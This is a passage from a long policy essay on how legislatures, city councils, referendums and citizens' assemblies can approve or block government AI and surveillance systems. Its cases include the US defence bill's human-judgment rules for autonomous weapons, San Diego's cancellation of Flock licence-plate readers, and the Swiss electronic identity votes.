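The bills also differ in when Congress is notified and which committees are included. Under Slotkin's bill, the secretary would notify Congress within five days after issuing a waiver, in an unclassified document that could have a classified annex. Gillibrand's bill would normally require 15 days' notice before deployment, but in extraordinary circumstances the secretary could give notice up to 48 hours afterwards. Her notices would go to the two armed services committees. Schiff's bill also lists the judiciary and intelligence committees among the "appropriate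 committees of Congress". That could matter for surveillance, because the judiciary committees are more used to considering the rights of people at home.

Notice before deployment gives Congress a chance to object in public, threaten the budget or call the secretary to a hearing. González was unimpressed by the internal sign-off in Gillibrand's bill, which could come from an undersecretary such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who strongly favours military AI. González also asked what penalties someone would face for breaking these laws. If the penalty is only a reprimand, people could ignore even a clear ban with little consequence.

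### The defence bill, from June to December

The annual defence bill was the most likely way for any of this to become law, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate committee's June text listed what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene in or stop its actions. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses.

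These rules would give the operator of the artillery drone an abort button and give investigators a record. They are easier to check than the word "appropriate", because an inspector can test whether the button works. They do not require the drone to wait for her approval, and they do not address how often people in her position overrule a machine. The office that would do the testing would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's budget request.

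Liang judged the text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. It also left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that it would effectively override Trump's order to update the directive, by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill. They are right about the principle, since a president can't repeal a statute with a memorandum. But if the statute repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon would keep considerable freedom to interpret it. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill although it included his provision, partly because of its $1.15 trillion cost.

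By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee's draft did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control, according to ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. The draft did include a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two versions. It is not yet clear whether the June rules survived. The parts of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on procurement and research include sections on autonomy in unmanned boats, drone formations and data security for AI systems, but no section heading mentions human judgment over force or nuclear launch. The rules could still be in a later part of the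 bill, on cyberspace, where the House draft had put its own AI policy sections.

The text released on 8 December was also still a bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not resolved all their disagreements. Even if all of the June text became law, the Pentagon would still decide which autonomous weapons to field, because the committee chose to write the department's own review into law instead of Gillibrand's proposed vote in Congress.

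## What happened where city councils were given a veto?

Gillibrand's proposed vote in Congress is untested, but American city councils have voted on police technology for years. More than 20 cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, which require the police, and often other departments, to get the council's approval before acquiring or using surveillance technology. Much of that technology is now AI, such as face recognition and cameras that read licence plates.

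Santa Clara County in California passed the first of these laws in June 2016, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) launched a national campaign for them that September. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* lists 25 jurisdictions with such laws and a combined population of 17.7 million. About half of those people live in New York City, where the law gives the council no vote, so the number living under a veto is much smaller.

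### What the model law requires

Suppose a police department wants software that searches camera footage for anyone who matches a description, such as a man in a red jacket. The ACLU's model bill, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires the department to go to the council before it applies for a grant or asks for bids. The department must write an impact report explaining how the software works, what it costs, whom it might harm and how the department would prevent that harm. It must also write a use policy listing permitted and forbidden searches, how long the police may keep the results, and who else may see them.

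Both documents must be online for at least 21 days before a public hearing. The council may then approve the software only if the benefits outweigh the costs, civil liberties are safe, and no community suffers a disparate impact. Few police tools could meet that last condition if a council took it literally.

If the council does nothing, the police can't use the software. For tools they already have, departments must start seeking approval within 120 days of the law taking effect. If the council hasn't approved a tool within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, the department must stop using it.

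After a tool is approved, the department reports each year on how it used the tool, who received the data, any complaints and audit results, and the cost. The council must then decide whether the tool still meets the standard and, if it doesn't, end its use or change the policy. Anyone can sue over a violation, and the city pays the legal costs of those who win. Officials who knowingly break the law face fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

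The bill also voids vendor secrecy agreements that conflict with it. Mailyn Fidler, a legal scholar who studied 14 early ordinances, reported in Lawfare that such agreements were still shielding technology from scrutiny.

Local versions of the model bill differ, but almost all require a council vote, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. Boston's requires one for funding, for purchases and for using an old tool in what the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Boston passes law requiring community control* calls a "new way". The model bill is vaguer about upgrades. It treats a tool as new only if its capabilities differ significantly from those of a version the council has approved. An update that lets ordinary cameras recognise faces would surely qualify, but the police would judge closer cases first, as an agency would under O'Keefe's scheme.

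### Nobody has counted the refusals

The model bill requires councils to publish how many requests they approved, rejected or sent back for changes each year. If every city did so, the reports would show how often councils refuse. But no study seems to have added up the figures for Oakland, San Francisco, Seattle, San Diego and Boston, let alone for all the jurisdictions.

The closest answer comes from *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, a study of Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco by the law professor Vincent Southerland. Because he lacked firm data, he worked from public records, news reports and interviews. He found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central in stopping police technology, apart from outright bans on particular tools. His research ended around 2022, before some of the biggest disputes.

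Others were more positive about the same period. Fidler thought the early laws had been reasonably successful, and DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, wrote that the laws appeared to be giving the public more insight and cities more control. These judgments are compatible with Southerland's, since a law can reveal a lot about police technology without stopping any of it.

Even a full count would miss the tools that departments never proposed because they expected to lose.

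In Oakland, where the council adopted its ordinance in 2018, recent votes mostly favoured the police. In November 2025 a council committee declined to advance a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, a company that sells licence plate readers. Campaigners quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) said two members, Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown, opposed it. A month later the full council approved the contract seven to one, with Brown in favour, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Two members of the city's privacy commission had resigned in frustration the month before the full council's vote, according to Hoodline (2025).

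The contract then stalled for reasons that had little to do with the vote. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) includes an interview with a local reporter who had confirmed with the police that the contract was still unsigned in August 2026.

### How San Diego came to say no

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend about $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which officials promoted as a way to monitor traffic and parking. In 2018 the police began using the footage to solve crimes. After a public backlash, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020 until the city had an ordinance, according to Cities Today.

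San Diego's city council passed a surveillance ordinance in August 2022, with concessions to the police. The ordinance exempted staff who work on federal task forces and capped the legal fees in lawsuits against the city at $15,000, as the San Diego Reader reported. Police could also use an unapproved tool in "exigent circumstances", according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech*.

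The city then had one year to get its existing tools approved. Staff found more than 300 that needed review, according to StateScoop, and none had reached the council by the time the year was nearly over. KPBS (2023) reported that in July 2023 the council voted unanimously to extend the deadline to September 2026 and to narrow the definition of surveillance technology. By January 2024 only one system, a network of streetlight cameras and license plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months.

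That month the council amended the law again, by six votes to two. The majority complained that the law required reviews of harmless things like key cards for city employees, according to Axios (2024). But the amendments also exempted security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can use, Courthouse News reported. Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted against the amendments, told KPBS (2024) he was worried about software that "supercharges" technology the council had already approved.

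The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that advocates blamed some of the delay on the city's failure to produce a full list of its technology and to fill a long-vacant seat on the Privacy Advisory Board, the volunteer body that reviews each tool for the council.

On 5 November 2025 that board recommended that the city stop using Flock's plate readers. A week later a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice, according to 10News. In December the full council let the police keep all 54 technologies up for review, voting five to three for the plate readers. But the police chief, Scott Wahl, said that months of work with the board had led the department to expand its audits and tighten its data-sharing rules, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025).

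Support for the readers collapsed the following autumn. Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for them several times, changed his mind in October because residents feared that immigration agents were using the data. A committee voted to end the contract, but the mayor could veto such a decision, as Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*. That month the mayor, Todd Gloria, said limits on the readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals".

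On 12 November 2026 news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, another longtime supporter, withdrew his support the same day. That gave opponents six of the nine seats, enough to override a veto, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS story that the campaign group PANA reprinted. The next day Gloria promised not to use his veto.

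The council voted seven to none on 16 November to end the programme, with two members absent. By noon the next day every police officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. Flock confirmed on Friday of that week that it had disconnected its services, and the city was arranging to delete all data the police had not already saved, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which reprints a Union-Tribune article.

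The refusal was about as complete as one can be, but the council was cancelling a system in use, which it had earlier approved and renewed. The ordinance lets a mayor veto such a cancellation. Until Campillo switched, Gloria could have kept the readers with a veto backed by only four of the nine council members, much as a president needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto.

It is also unclear how much the ordinance mattered. The council of Albany, a small city near Oakland, got rid of its plate readers in September 2026 by voting down a new contract (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). San Diego's council could probably have done something similar with its ordinary control over spending. But the ordinance gave opponents a year of published policies, formal advice against the readers, and a yearly vote that the council president could bring forward from December once the scandal broke. I suspect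 the council would have refused later, if at all, without the ordinance.

### Secret purchases, borrowed searches and private cameras

Police in Seattle got around an early ordinance by not telling the council what they had bought. In 2012 activists learned that the department had acquired two drones, a network of waterfront cameras and a wireless network that could track phones. The council responded in 2013 with a law requiring its approval before such purchases. Several months after the law took effect, an activist discovered that the police had not submitted any technologies for approval.

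In 2014 the company Geofeedia offered the department software that monitored social media posts and located the people who wrote them. One of its executives said the software could forecast the likelihood of violence at a protest. The police acquired it without telling the council, which made the council's veto useless for about two years, until the public found out through the press in 2016. The department reportedly admitted that it might have broken the ordinance, and the city's chief technology officer agreed. The department maintained that officers had used the software for criminal investigations, not to watch lawful political activity. Southerland, who recounts the episode, credits it with leading to a stronger ordinance in 2017.

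Police can also get around a ban by asking another agency to use the tool for them. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance included the first ban by an American city on government use of face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had since asked outside agencies to run face searches for them at least five times.

The New Orleans city council had no purchase to vote on when police began receiving face recognition alerts, because a private non-profit, Project NOLA, owned and ran the system. The city had banned police face recognition in 2020, but in 2022 the council allowed it for identifying suspects in violent crimes, with safeguards and reports to the council. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that Project NOLA had been scanning faces with its network of more than 200 cameras and sending automatic alerts to officers' phones. The police chief had suspended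 the alerts a month earlier.

The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* anticipated this problem, noting that government employees already use private tools for work. A veto over purchases gives a council little control over free trials or officers' personal accounts.

Even when a council knows about a tool, it may not receive the reports it relies on. In 2021 Brian Hofer, who helped write Oakland's ordinance and chaired its privacy commission, sued the city. He alleged that the police had withheld use policies for older technologies and had not audited their license plate readers since 2018, according to a news story reposted on the blog mesazona (2021).

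Police have less need for workarounds if the city relaxes the law. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed a measure, placed on the ballot by the mayor, that lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before sending the Board of Supervisors a policy. Police may then keep using it unless the board disapproves. For much of what they buy, police no longer need the board's approval first.

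### What New York's law leaves out

New York's council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in 2020. The act includes most of the model bill's disclosure rules but gives the council no vote. Before using a new tool, the police must publish a draft policy and take public comments, which they are free to reject.

| | Model bill | San Diego | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
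| Before police use a new tool | The council must approve it | The council must approve it | The police must publish a draft policy 90 days ahead |
| Tools already in use | Must stop if the council has not approved them within 180 days | Could continue for four years without a vote | Continue once the police publish a policy |
| Who can end an approved tool | The council, at a yearly review | The council, subject to the mayor's veto | The police, or the council by passing a new law |

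The New York police's robot dog, Digidog, shows the difference a council vote makes. The police acquired it in August 2020 and used it about half a dozen times, including at a hostage situation and a public housing building. Videos of it spread online, members of Congress condemned it, and the police gave it up in April 2021. Public anger had worked faster than most council votes, but no public body had made a decision that bound the police. Two years later a new mayor, Eric Adams, brought the robot back.

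If the San Diego police want their plate readers back, they will have to ask the council in public. This protection is modest, since a different council could say yes. The required vote also gives a council more bargaining power. Wahl's department had a reason to tighten its data rules before December 2025 because it needed five votes, whereas New York's police need none. New York's POST Act still has value, though. Seattle's council had a veto but no information for two years, and it might have been better off with a law like the POST Act and a police department that obeyed it.

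### Too slow, or too ready to approve?

Officials who have to comply with these laws say, with some justification, that compliance takes too much time and money. San Diego's list covered far more than policing, and in July 2026, two months before the extended deadline, 24 technologies in about 11 departments were still waiting for the Privacy Advisory Board. San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) records that they included tools at the library and the parks department, and that the board expected to start on them by September. San Francisco's face recognition ban was also too broad. It covered city-issued iPhones that unlock with the user's face, so the city had to amend it within months.

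Delay can harm residents as well as use up staff time. Oakland's police cited a 42% fall in vehicle theft in 2025 and credited the plate readers with helping them make arrests, according to Hoodline. Car theft was falling across the country that year, so the plate readers can't explain the whole decline. But if they caused even a small part of it, an eight-month review means more stolen cars.

Critics on the other side say that councils approve too much and make surveillance look respectable. According to Southerland, groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argue that once a tool has been through hearings and a vote, officials can answer any complaint by saying that the community has already vetted it. He compares the ordinances to the federal wiretap law of 1968, which imposed strict limits on a practice that had nearly been outlawed. But over the following decades, wiretapping increased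 and Congress kept adding crimes that could justify it.

The cities' records give some support for this. San Diego's council kept 54 technologies in one evening. In June 2026 Oakland's privacy commission voted five to none to accept a report on police requests for footage, and the minutes in Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) record "No Discussion". The report may not have needed much discussion, though, because the footage came from cameras that catch people dumping rubbish.

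Southerland wants to end police surveillance, so he judges an ordinance by how much technology it stops. Someone who thinks plate readers are useful would count an approval with tighter rules as a success. Despite his doubts, Southerland would keep the ordinances, because campaigners can use the disclosures to build opposition. Campaigners in San Diego did roughly that four years after the ordinance passed, although the December 2025 approval let the city keep using its plate readers for another year.

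### Why some cities never got a veto

A council usually has to pass an ordinance over the objections of the people it would restrict. Fidler and Liu (2020), in *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances*, studied five cities where proposals had stalled: St. Louis, Hartford, Miami Beach, Ann Arbor and Northampton, Massachusetts. In three of them, the mayor could veto laws and opposed the ordinance or favoured more surveillance. The mayor of St. Louis countered with her own executive order, and her office's slow answers to the council's questions delayed the bill by at least six months. Northampton's mayor vetoed an ordinance in 2017, saying it was not comprehensive enough.

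Police opposition stopped other proposals before they reached a mayor. In Miami Beach, the ordinance never appeared on the agenda again after the police sent the council a memo opposing it in July 2017. Proposals were also harder to pass when the debate narrowed to cameras, which many residents like, or when opponents warned about crime and cost.

Fidler and Liu did not check how often the police had objected in the 14 places that passed laws, so their study can't show that these obstacles explain why other places didn't. In Lawrence, Massachusetts, the mayor vetoed the surveillance ordinance in 2018 and a set of camera rules in 2019, and the council overrode him both times.

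### What a national veto could copy

San Diego's experience supports O'Keefe's idea of requiring Congress's approval only for a short list of dangerous functions. The city struggled to review 300 technologies, and American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025. If Congress had to vote on all of them, it would either fall far behind or approve them in bulk.

How a law treats systems already in use matters just as much. San Diego's council voted unanimously to extend its one-year grace period to four years, and the existing tools kept running throughout. A national law could copy the model bill's 180-day cut-off, but the legislature could later extend it, and would be more tempted to if an agency warned that benefits would otherwise stop within days.

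A council that votes on one system at a time can overlook the combined effect of several. In March 2026, Berkeley's council considered three police proposals, for fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones, all from Flock, which already ran the city's plate readers. Berkeley PAB (2026), the city's police oversight board, warned that together they would put all of the department's active surveillance on one company's platform. The board had received the main contract only eight days earlier. O'Keefe's exception for narrow AI has the same weakness.

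Other features of the local experience would not carry over. The public can see a camera on a lamppost but not software that ranks tax returns for audit. Journalists would also have had much more trouble exposing the misuse in San Diego if an intelligence agency had been responsible. The plate readers were easy to give up, because detectives could go back to working without them the next morning. A benefits office that had dismissed its examiners couldn't give up its software that quickly.

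San Diego's council had no power over federal task forces, and San Francisco's ban did not bind the neighbouring police who ran the searches. Congress has an advantage here because it can write one law for every federal agency, but it would still have to deal with private companies and foreign allies that offer the same service.

A Congress controlled by the president's party would have less reason to refuse an AI system, however, because most of its members would support the administration that would use it. San Diego's mayor and council members were all Democrats, and several of those who turned against the plate readers did so partly because they feared what a Republican administration in Washington might do with the data.

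## Can voters block a government AI system directly?

A legislature whose majority supports the executive may never veto a government's AI. A popular referendum lets voters bypass that majority. If enough of them sign a petition against a law, the whole electorate votes on whether to keep it. *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026) treats this as giving every voter a share in the veto that normally belongs to elected representatives. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans have this power only in the states and cities that provide it.

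### From petition to vote

Suppose the Swiss parliament passes a law that lets an AI system decide claims for disability pensions. Opponents have 100 days from the law's publication to collect 50,000 valid signatures. If they succeed, a majority of those voting must accept the law before it can come into force, as ch.ch's *How is a referendum launched?* explains.

Italians can vote to repeal a law that is already in force, or just part of it. Ohio's rules are closer to Switzerland's.

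| | Switzerland | Italy | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 50,000 | 500,000 | 6% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, with a minimum share from half the counties |
| Time to collect them | 100 days | Three months | 90 days |
| Turnout needed | None | More than half of eligible voters | None |
| Before the vote | The law waits | The law stays in force | The law waits |
| Main exclusions | Emergency laws lasting a year or less | Taxes, budgets, pardons and treaties | Taxes, current spending and emergency laws |

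The Swiss and Italian signature thresholds are each about 1% of eligible voters. Ohio's was about 248,000 signatures after the 2022 election, or roughly 3% of registered voters.

Italy's turnout rule matters more than its signature rule. People who want to keep a law can defeat a repeal by not voting. In June 2025 Italians voted on repealing four labour rules and easing one on citizenship. Most of those who voted supported repealing the labour rules, but all five proposals failed because only about 30% of the electorate took part.

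International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, as finding that voters oppose a law more readily before it is in force than after they have seen it applied. Opponents of the pension system would therefore have a better chance in Switzerland, where the vote comes before the law takes effect, than in Italy, where it comes after. But Swiss voters would know less about how well the system works, and might reject one they would have been glad to keep after a year.

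### Why a purchase rarely reaches the ballot

Swiss voters can challenge federal laws, some treaties, and those parliamentary decrees that the constitution or a law opens to a vote, according to International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are optional at the national level*. A software contract is none of these, so if a pensions office already has the power to decide claims and buys an AI system from its ordinary budget, opponents can't petition for a referendum on the purchase. Italians had the same problem with the algorithm that sent teachers to posts far from home, because the education ministry chose to use it without a law that voters could repeal.

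American courts draw a similar line between legislative acts, which voters can challenge by referendum, and administrative ones, which they usually can't. In 1996 the council of Cuyahoga Falls, Ohio, approved a site plan for low-income apartments, and voters overturned the approval in a referendum. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 1998 that the vote was invalid because the council had only applied existing law to one project. A city that buys AI software under its existing purchasing rules could probably argue that the purchase is administrative too.

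This limit makes sense because if 1% of voters could suspend any contract for months, a company that lost a tender could pay for a petition against the winner.

Egger and Magni-Berton note that Switzerland has referendums on major public expenditure, which are common in its cantons. But an AI system's price is a poor guide to its effect on people. A system licensed for 400,000 francs might decide 60,000 benefit claims and still fall far below the threshold for a vote, while a new road bridge would easily reach it.

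Swiss voters have also blocked a particular purchase by rejecting the law to fund it. In 2014 the government needed a law to fund 22 Gripen fighter jets. Opponents forced a referendum, and 53.4% voted no. In 2020 parliament asked voters to approve up to six billion francs for jets without naming a model, and 50.1% agreed. The government later chose the American F-35. Opponents collected signatures for an initiative against it, but the government signed the contract before a vote could take place.

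A country could make AI deployments subject to referendum by adopting O'Keefe's prior-approval scheme, since each approval would be a law that voters could challenge. The approval would have to name the system, or voters would be in the same position as the Swiss in 2020. Voters would also have to be able to challenge the approval even if it appropriated money. In November 2012 Michigan's voters rejected a law that let state-appointed managers take over struggling cities. A month later legislators passed a similar law that included an appropriation, which exempted it from referendum.

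Repealing a law works less well, because the repeal may not ban anything. Italy's AI law of 2025 requires a human official to remain responsible for decisions made with AI. If voters repealed that requirement, agencies could keep using their AI and would have one less rule to follow.

### The Swiss votes on electronic identity

The closest precedent is the electronic identity, or e-ID, that the Swiss government proposed in 2018. People could use it to log in to public services and to private ones such as phone contracts. The state would confirm people's identities, but private companies would issue and run the e-ID. In *Mangelndes Vertrauen in private Lösung bringt die E-ID zum Absturz*, Frick (2022) describes how left-wing and Green members of parliament tried to have the state issue and run it instead, but lost in both chambers. Parliament added stricter data protection rules and a supervisory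 commission, then passed the law by 144 votes to 51 in one chamber and 35 to 2 in the other.

Parliament had misjudged the public. A poll commissioned by the law's opponents had found that more than 80% of respondents wanted the state to issue the e-ID. Campaigners led by two digital rights groups forced a referendum, and on 7 March 2021, 64.4% of voters rejected the law, with a majority against it in every canton.

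Both sides took the result as a vote against private providers, not against an e-ID itself. The survey evidence supports this reading. Frick reports that opponents cared most about data protection and the role of the state, and that even among yes voters, 54% agreed that the state should issue the e-ID.

Three days after the vote, members of parliament from all camps filed motions for a state e-ID that would collect little data and use decentralised storage. The government then consulted its critics, according to Swissinfo's *How digital civil society helped shape the Swiss e-ID* (2025). Erik Schönenberger of the Digital Society, one of the groups that had fought the first law, called the process "exemplary" and campaigned for the second. Under the second law, the federal government issues the e-ID, which is free and voluntary. People buying alcohol online should be able to prove they are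 adults without giving their date of birth.

The Swiss parliament passed the new e-ID Act by 170 votes to 25 in one chamber and 43 to 1 in the other, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament adopts the e-ID Act* (2024). Opponents again forced a referendum, with 55,344 valid signatures by the Federal Chancellery's count. On 28 September 2025, voters approved the law with 50.4% in favour, a margin of 21,270 votes.

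Factors unrelated to the e-ID could have decided a result that close. Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters’ acceptance of e-ID* argued that a tax question on the same ballot had drawn conservative rural voters to the polls and nearly defeated the law. Age mattered too. Most people under 40 who voted supported the law, according to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025), but only a little over a third of that age group voted, compared with 65% of those over 70.

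The government made further concessions even though it had won. Companies must now list in a public register what data they want and why, and the e-ID app will warn users about companies that ask for too much, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026). The government planned to launch the e-ID on 1 December 2026 but dropped that date in June. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026) attributes this to advances in AI, which mean the e-ID needs better protection against malware and deepfakes. In November campaigners were promoting an initiative to keep the e-ID voluntary and stop the state from using its digital wallets for surveillance, according to Inside IT's *Volksinitiative will Freiwilligkeit der E-ID absichern* (2026).

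The 2021 vote therefore worked as a veto. No private e-ID launched under the law, and the replacement addressed the main objection. But the vote also delayed a national e-ID, which the Swiss still don't have eight years after the first proposal.

A no vote on an AI system might be harder to interpret than the 2021 vote. In 2021 the opponents had campaigned on one clear demand, which made it easy to write a second law. With an AI system, voters could object to the vendor, to the data the system uses, or to any machine doing the job, and their ballots wouldn't show which. The political scientist Marc Bühlmann told Swissinfo that how politicians interpret a no vote is itself a political decision.

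### Data centres on the ballot

In the United States, voters have started to use ballot measures against the data centres that house AI. By April 2026, communities in Wisconsin, Nevada, California, Maryland, Arizona and Ohio were trying to ban data centres or require voters to approve them, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), a newsletter for industry. A proposed statewide measure in Ohio would prohibit any data centre that needs 25 megawatts or more.

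Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. In Wisconsin, 69% of voters thought data centres cost more than they were worth, including 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. MultiState also warns companies that they have little chance to influence an initiative once it qualifies for the ballot, whereas they can lobby legislators throughout a bill's passage.

These campaigns are good evidence that people will organise against AI when they can. But data centres are usually private, and they affect their neighbours' land, water and electricity bills, which local governments already regulate, whereas a system that scores benefit claims has no neighbours to organise against it.

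Banning data centres wouldn't stop a government from using an AI system either. If Ohio's voters approved the 25-megawatt limit, the state's welfare department could still run its AI on servers in Virginia. The limit would also apply equally to a data centre that served hospitals and one that served the police.

### What a citizens' assembly could add

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, usually to reflect the population's mix of age, sex and region. They hear from experts, question them and make recommendations. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge different AI proposals. An assembly can show what people think after studying a proposal for several days.

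In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked 50 members of the public to study face recognition and other biometric technology. They called for stronger laws and independent oversight, but nobody had to act on their recommendations. Such citizens' assemblies usually can't make binding decisions, because constitutions give lawmaking power to elected bodies and voters can't remove an assembly's members if they dislike the result. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

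British Columbia gave an assembly of about 160 citizens more power by committing in advance to hold a referendum on whatever they recommended. The assembly designed a new voting system in 2004. In 2005, 57.7% of voters approved the plan, short of the 60% the government required. The scholars John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright went further and proposed a legislature with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot, so that ordinary citizens could block a bill.

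Nobody seems to have made a detailed proposal to give an assembly either power over government AI. The British Columbian model looks like the better fit. An assembly could spend two weekends examining the disability system, with access to its test results and vendor, then decide whether to send it to a public vote.

A final veto for a randomly selected assembly would make the decision depend too much on who was selected. If the public were evenly split on a system, a random group of 100 people would have at least 60 on one side about 6% of the time, before hearing any evidence. The organisers also choose the experts, so the agency that wants the system shouldn't run the assembly.

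### Writing the rules instead of refusing a system

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes involving the public earlier, in deciding how AI should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written constitution, but Abiri objects that a private company has no authority to make such political choices for everyone. He proposes that each country write its own constitution for AI and require developers to train all powerful models on it, whether the state or a private company uses them.

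The process would begin with a campaign of public education, after which anyone could contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, officials and representatives would then draft the constitution in private, so that they could bargain freely. The public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum. An "AI Court" would hear complaints that a system had broken the constitution, and developers would use its rulings to train later models.

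This would let people influence thousands of systems with one vote, which no referendum on a single deployment could do. Under Krell's proposed amendment in California, voters would also approve a general rule, though only for lawmaking. But most voters might ratify a rule that AI must treat people fairly and still not want AI to decide disability claims, and Abiri's plan would give them no separate way to refuse it. It would not let a smaller community refuse a system either, whereas Mei and Broyde would let one decline a system that the rest of the country accepts.

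The court would also be slow to help anyone. Abiri accepts that developers can't constantly retrain models already in use, so the court's rulings would mostly shape new ones. A claimant might win her case and still have the same model assess her again the next month. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment, and it assumes that training a model on a constitution works as the model's developers say.

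### Complexity, secrecy and minorities

Most voters couldn't evaluate an AI system's code, but they may not have to. In 2021 the Swiss were mainly deciding whether they trusted companies or the state with their identity, which didn't require understanding encryption. The 2025 vote is less reassuring because many voters may have been judging digital technology in general rather than the much-improved law in front of them. Of the people who thought digitalisation made life simpler, 85% voted yes, compared with only 15% of those who saw it as a problem for society. Swiss voters also had unusual experience, since by some accounts Switzerland holds a fifth of the world's national referendums, according to *Switzerland's Trek Toward a National Digital Identity System* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

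Oregon has tried an inexpensive way to inform voters about ballot measures. In some elections since 2010, about two dozen randomly chosen voters have questioned both campaigns on a measure and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. A similar panel could tell voters how often a government AI system makes mistakes and whom those mistakes affect.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because an intelligence agency can't describe its system to the whole electorate without also describing it to the people it watches. Voters can still decide what the agency may do. In 2016, 65.5% of Swiss voters accepted a law that let their intelligence service hack computers and search internet traffic passing through cables. They could judge those powers without knowing which software the service would use. A similar vote on AI would be less meaningful, because two systems used under the same legal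 powers can differ greatly in how many innocent people they flag.

A majority may also be happy to use AI on other people. A Swiss law let insurers send detectives to watch people who claimed disability and other benefits. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2016 that such surveillance lacked a proper legal basis. Opponents easily forced a referendum on the law in 2018, but 64.7% voted for it. San Francisco's voters also loosened their city's controls on police technology in 2024.

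A low signature threshold lets a small group make everyone else consider its case. If an AI system scored 3% of Swiss voters, those voters alone could supply three times the signatures needed, but they would still have to persuade many others to win. Majorities can also veto things that a minority needs, as when the voters of Cuyahoga Falls tried to stop the low-income apartments. Referendums can therefore add to the protection that courts give minorities, but it would be dangerous to rely on them instead of courts.

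### Altman's warning

The political scientist David Altman thinks AI could overwhelm direct democracy itself. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts an initiative for mass deportations, finds the people most likely to sign it and sends volunteers to their doors. Fake residents then argue for it in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote. He says drafting, collecting signatures and persuading people used to be expensive, which kept out proposals with little organised support.

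The scenario is invented, and the recent votes he criticises for haste, in Hungary and Qatar, came from governments and not from petitions. Some of it also applies less to a popular referendum than to an initiative. Opponents of a government AI system don't have to draft anything, because the law they want to stop already exists. In Switzerland, officials check signatures against the electoral register, so a fake online resident can't sign. (Human fraud is still possible: in 2024 Swiss newspapers reported that paid collectors had forged signatures.)

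Signatures have already become easier to collect, even without AI. In 2024 Italians used a new government website to collect more than 500,000 signatures for the citizenship referendum within a few weeks. If AI made this as easy everywhere, campaigners might challenge every law that approved an AI system, and each system would have to wait for a vote. Requiring more signatures would block frivolous petitions, but also petitions from small groups with a real grievance. Having an assembly choose which petitions go to a vote might be fairer.

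Persuasion is the more serious problem, because the state and its suppliers can use AI too, and they would often have more money than the people they were trying to persuade. In 2025 Swisscom, a state-controlled Swiss telecoms company, gave 30,000 francs to a committee campaigning for the e-ID. Several people and groups challenged the result, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Beschwerden verspätet* (2026) explains that they complained about this donation too late. They had three days from when they could have discovered it, and the court expected voters to have checked an official website by 30 August, four weeks before the vote.

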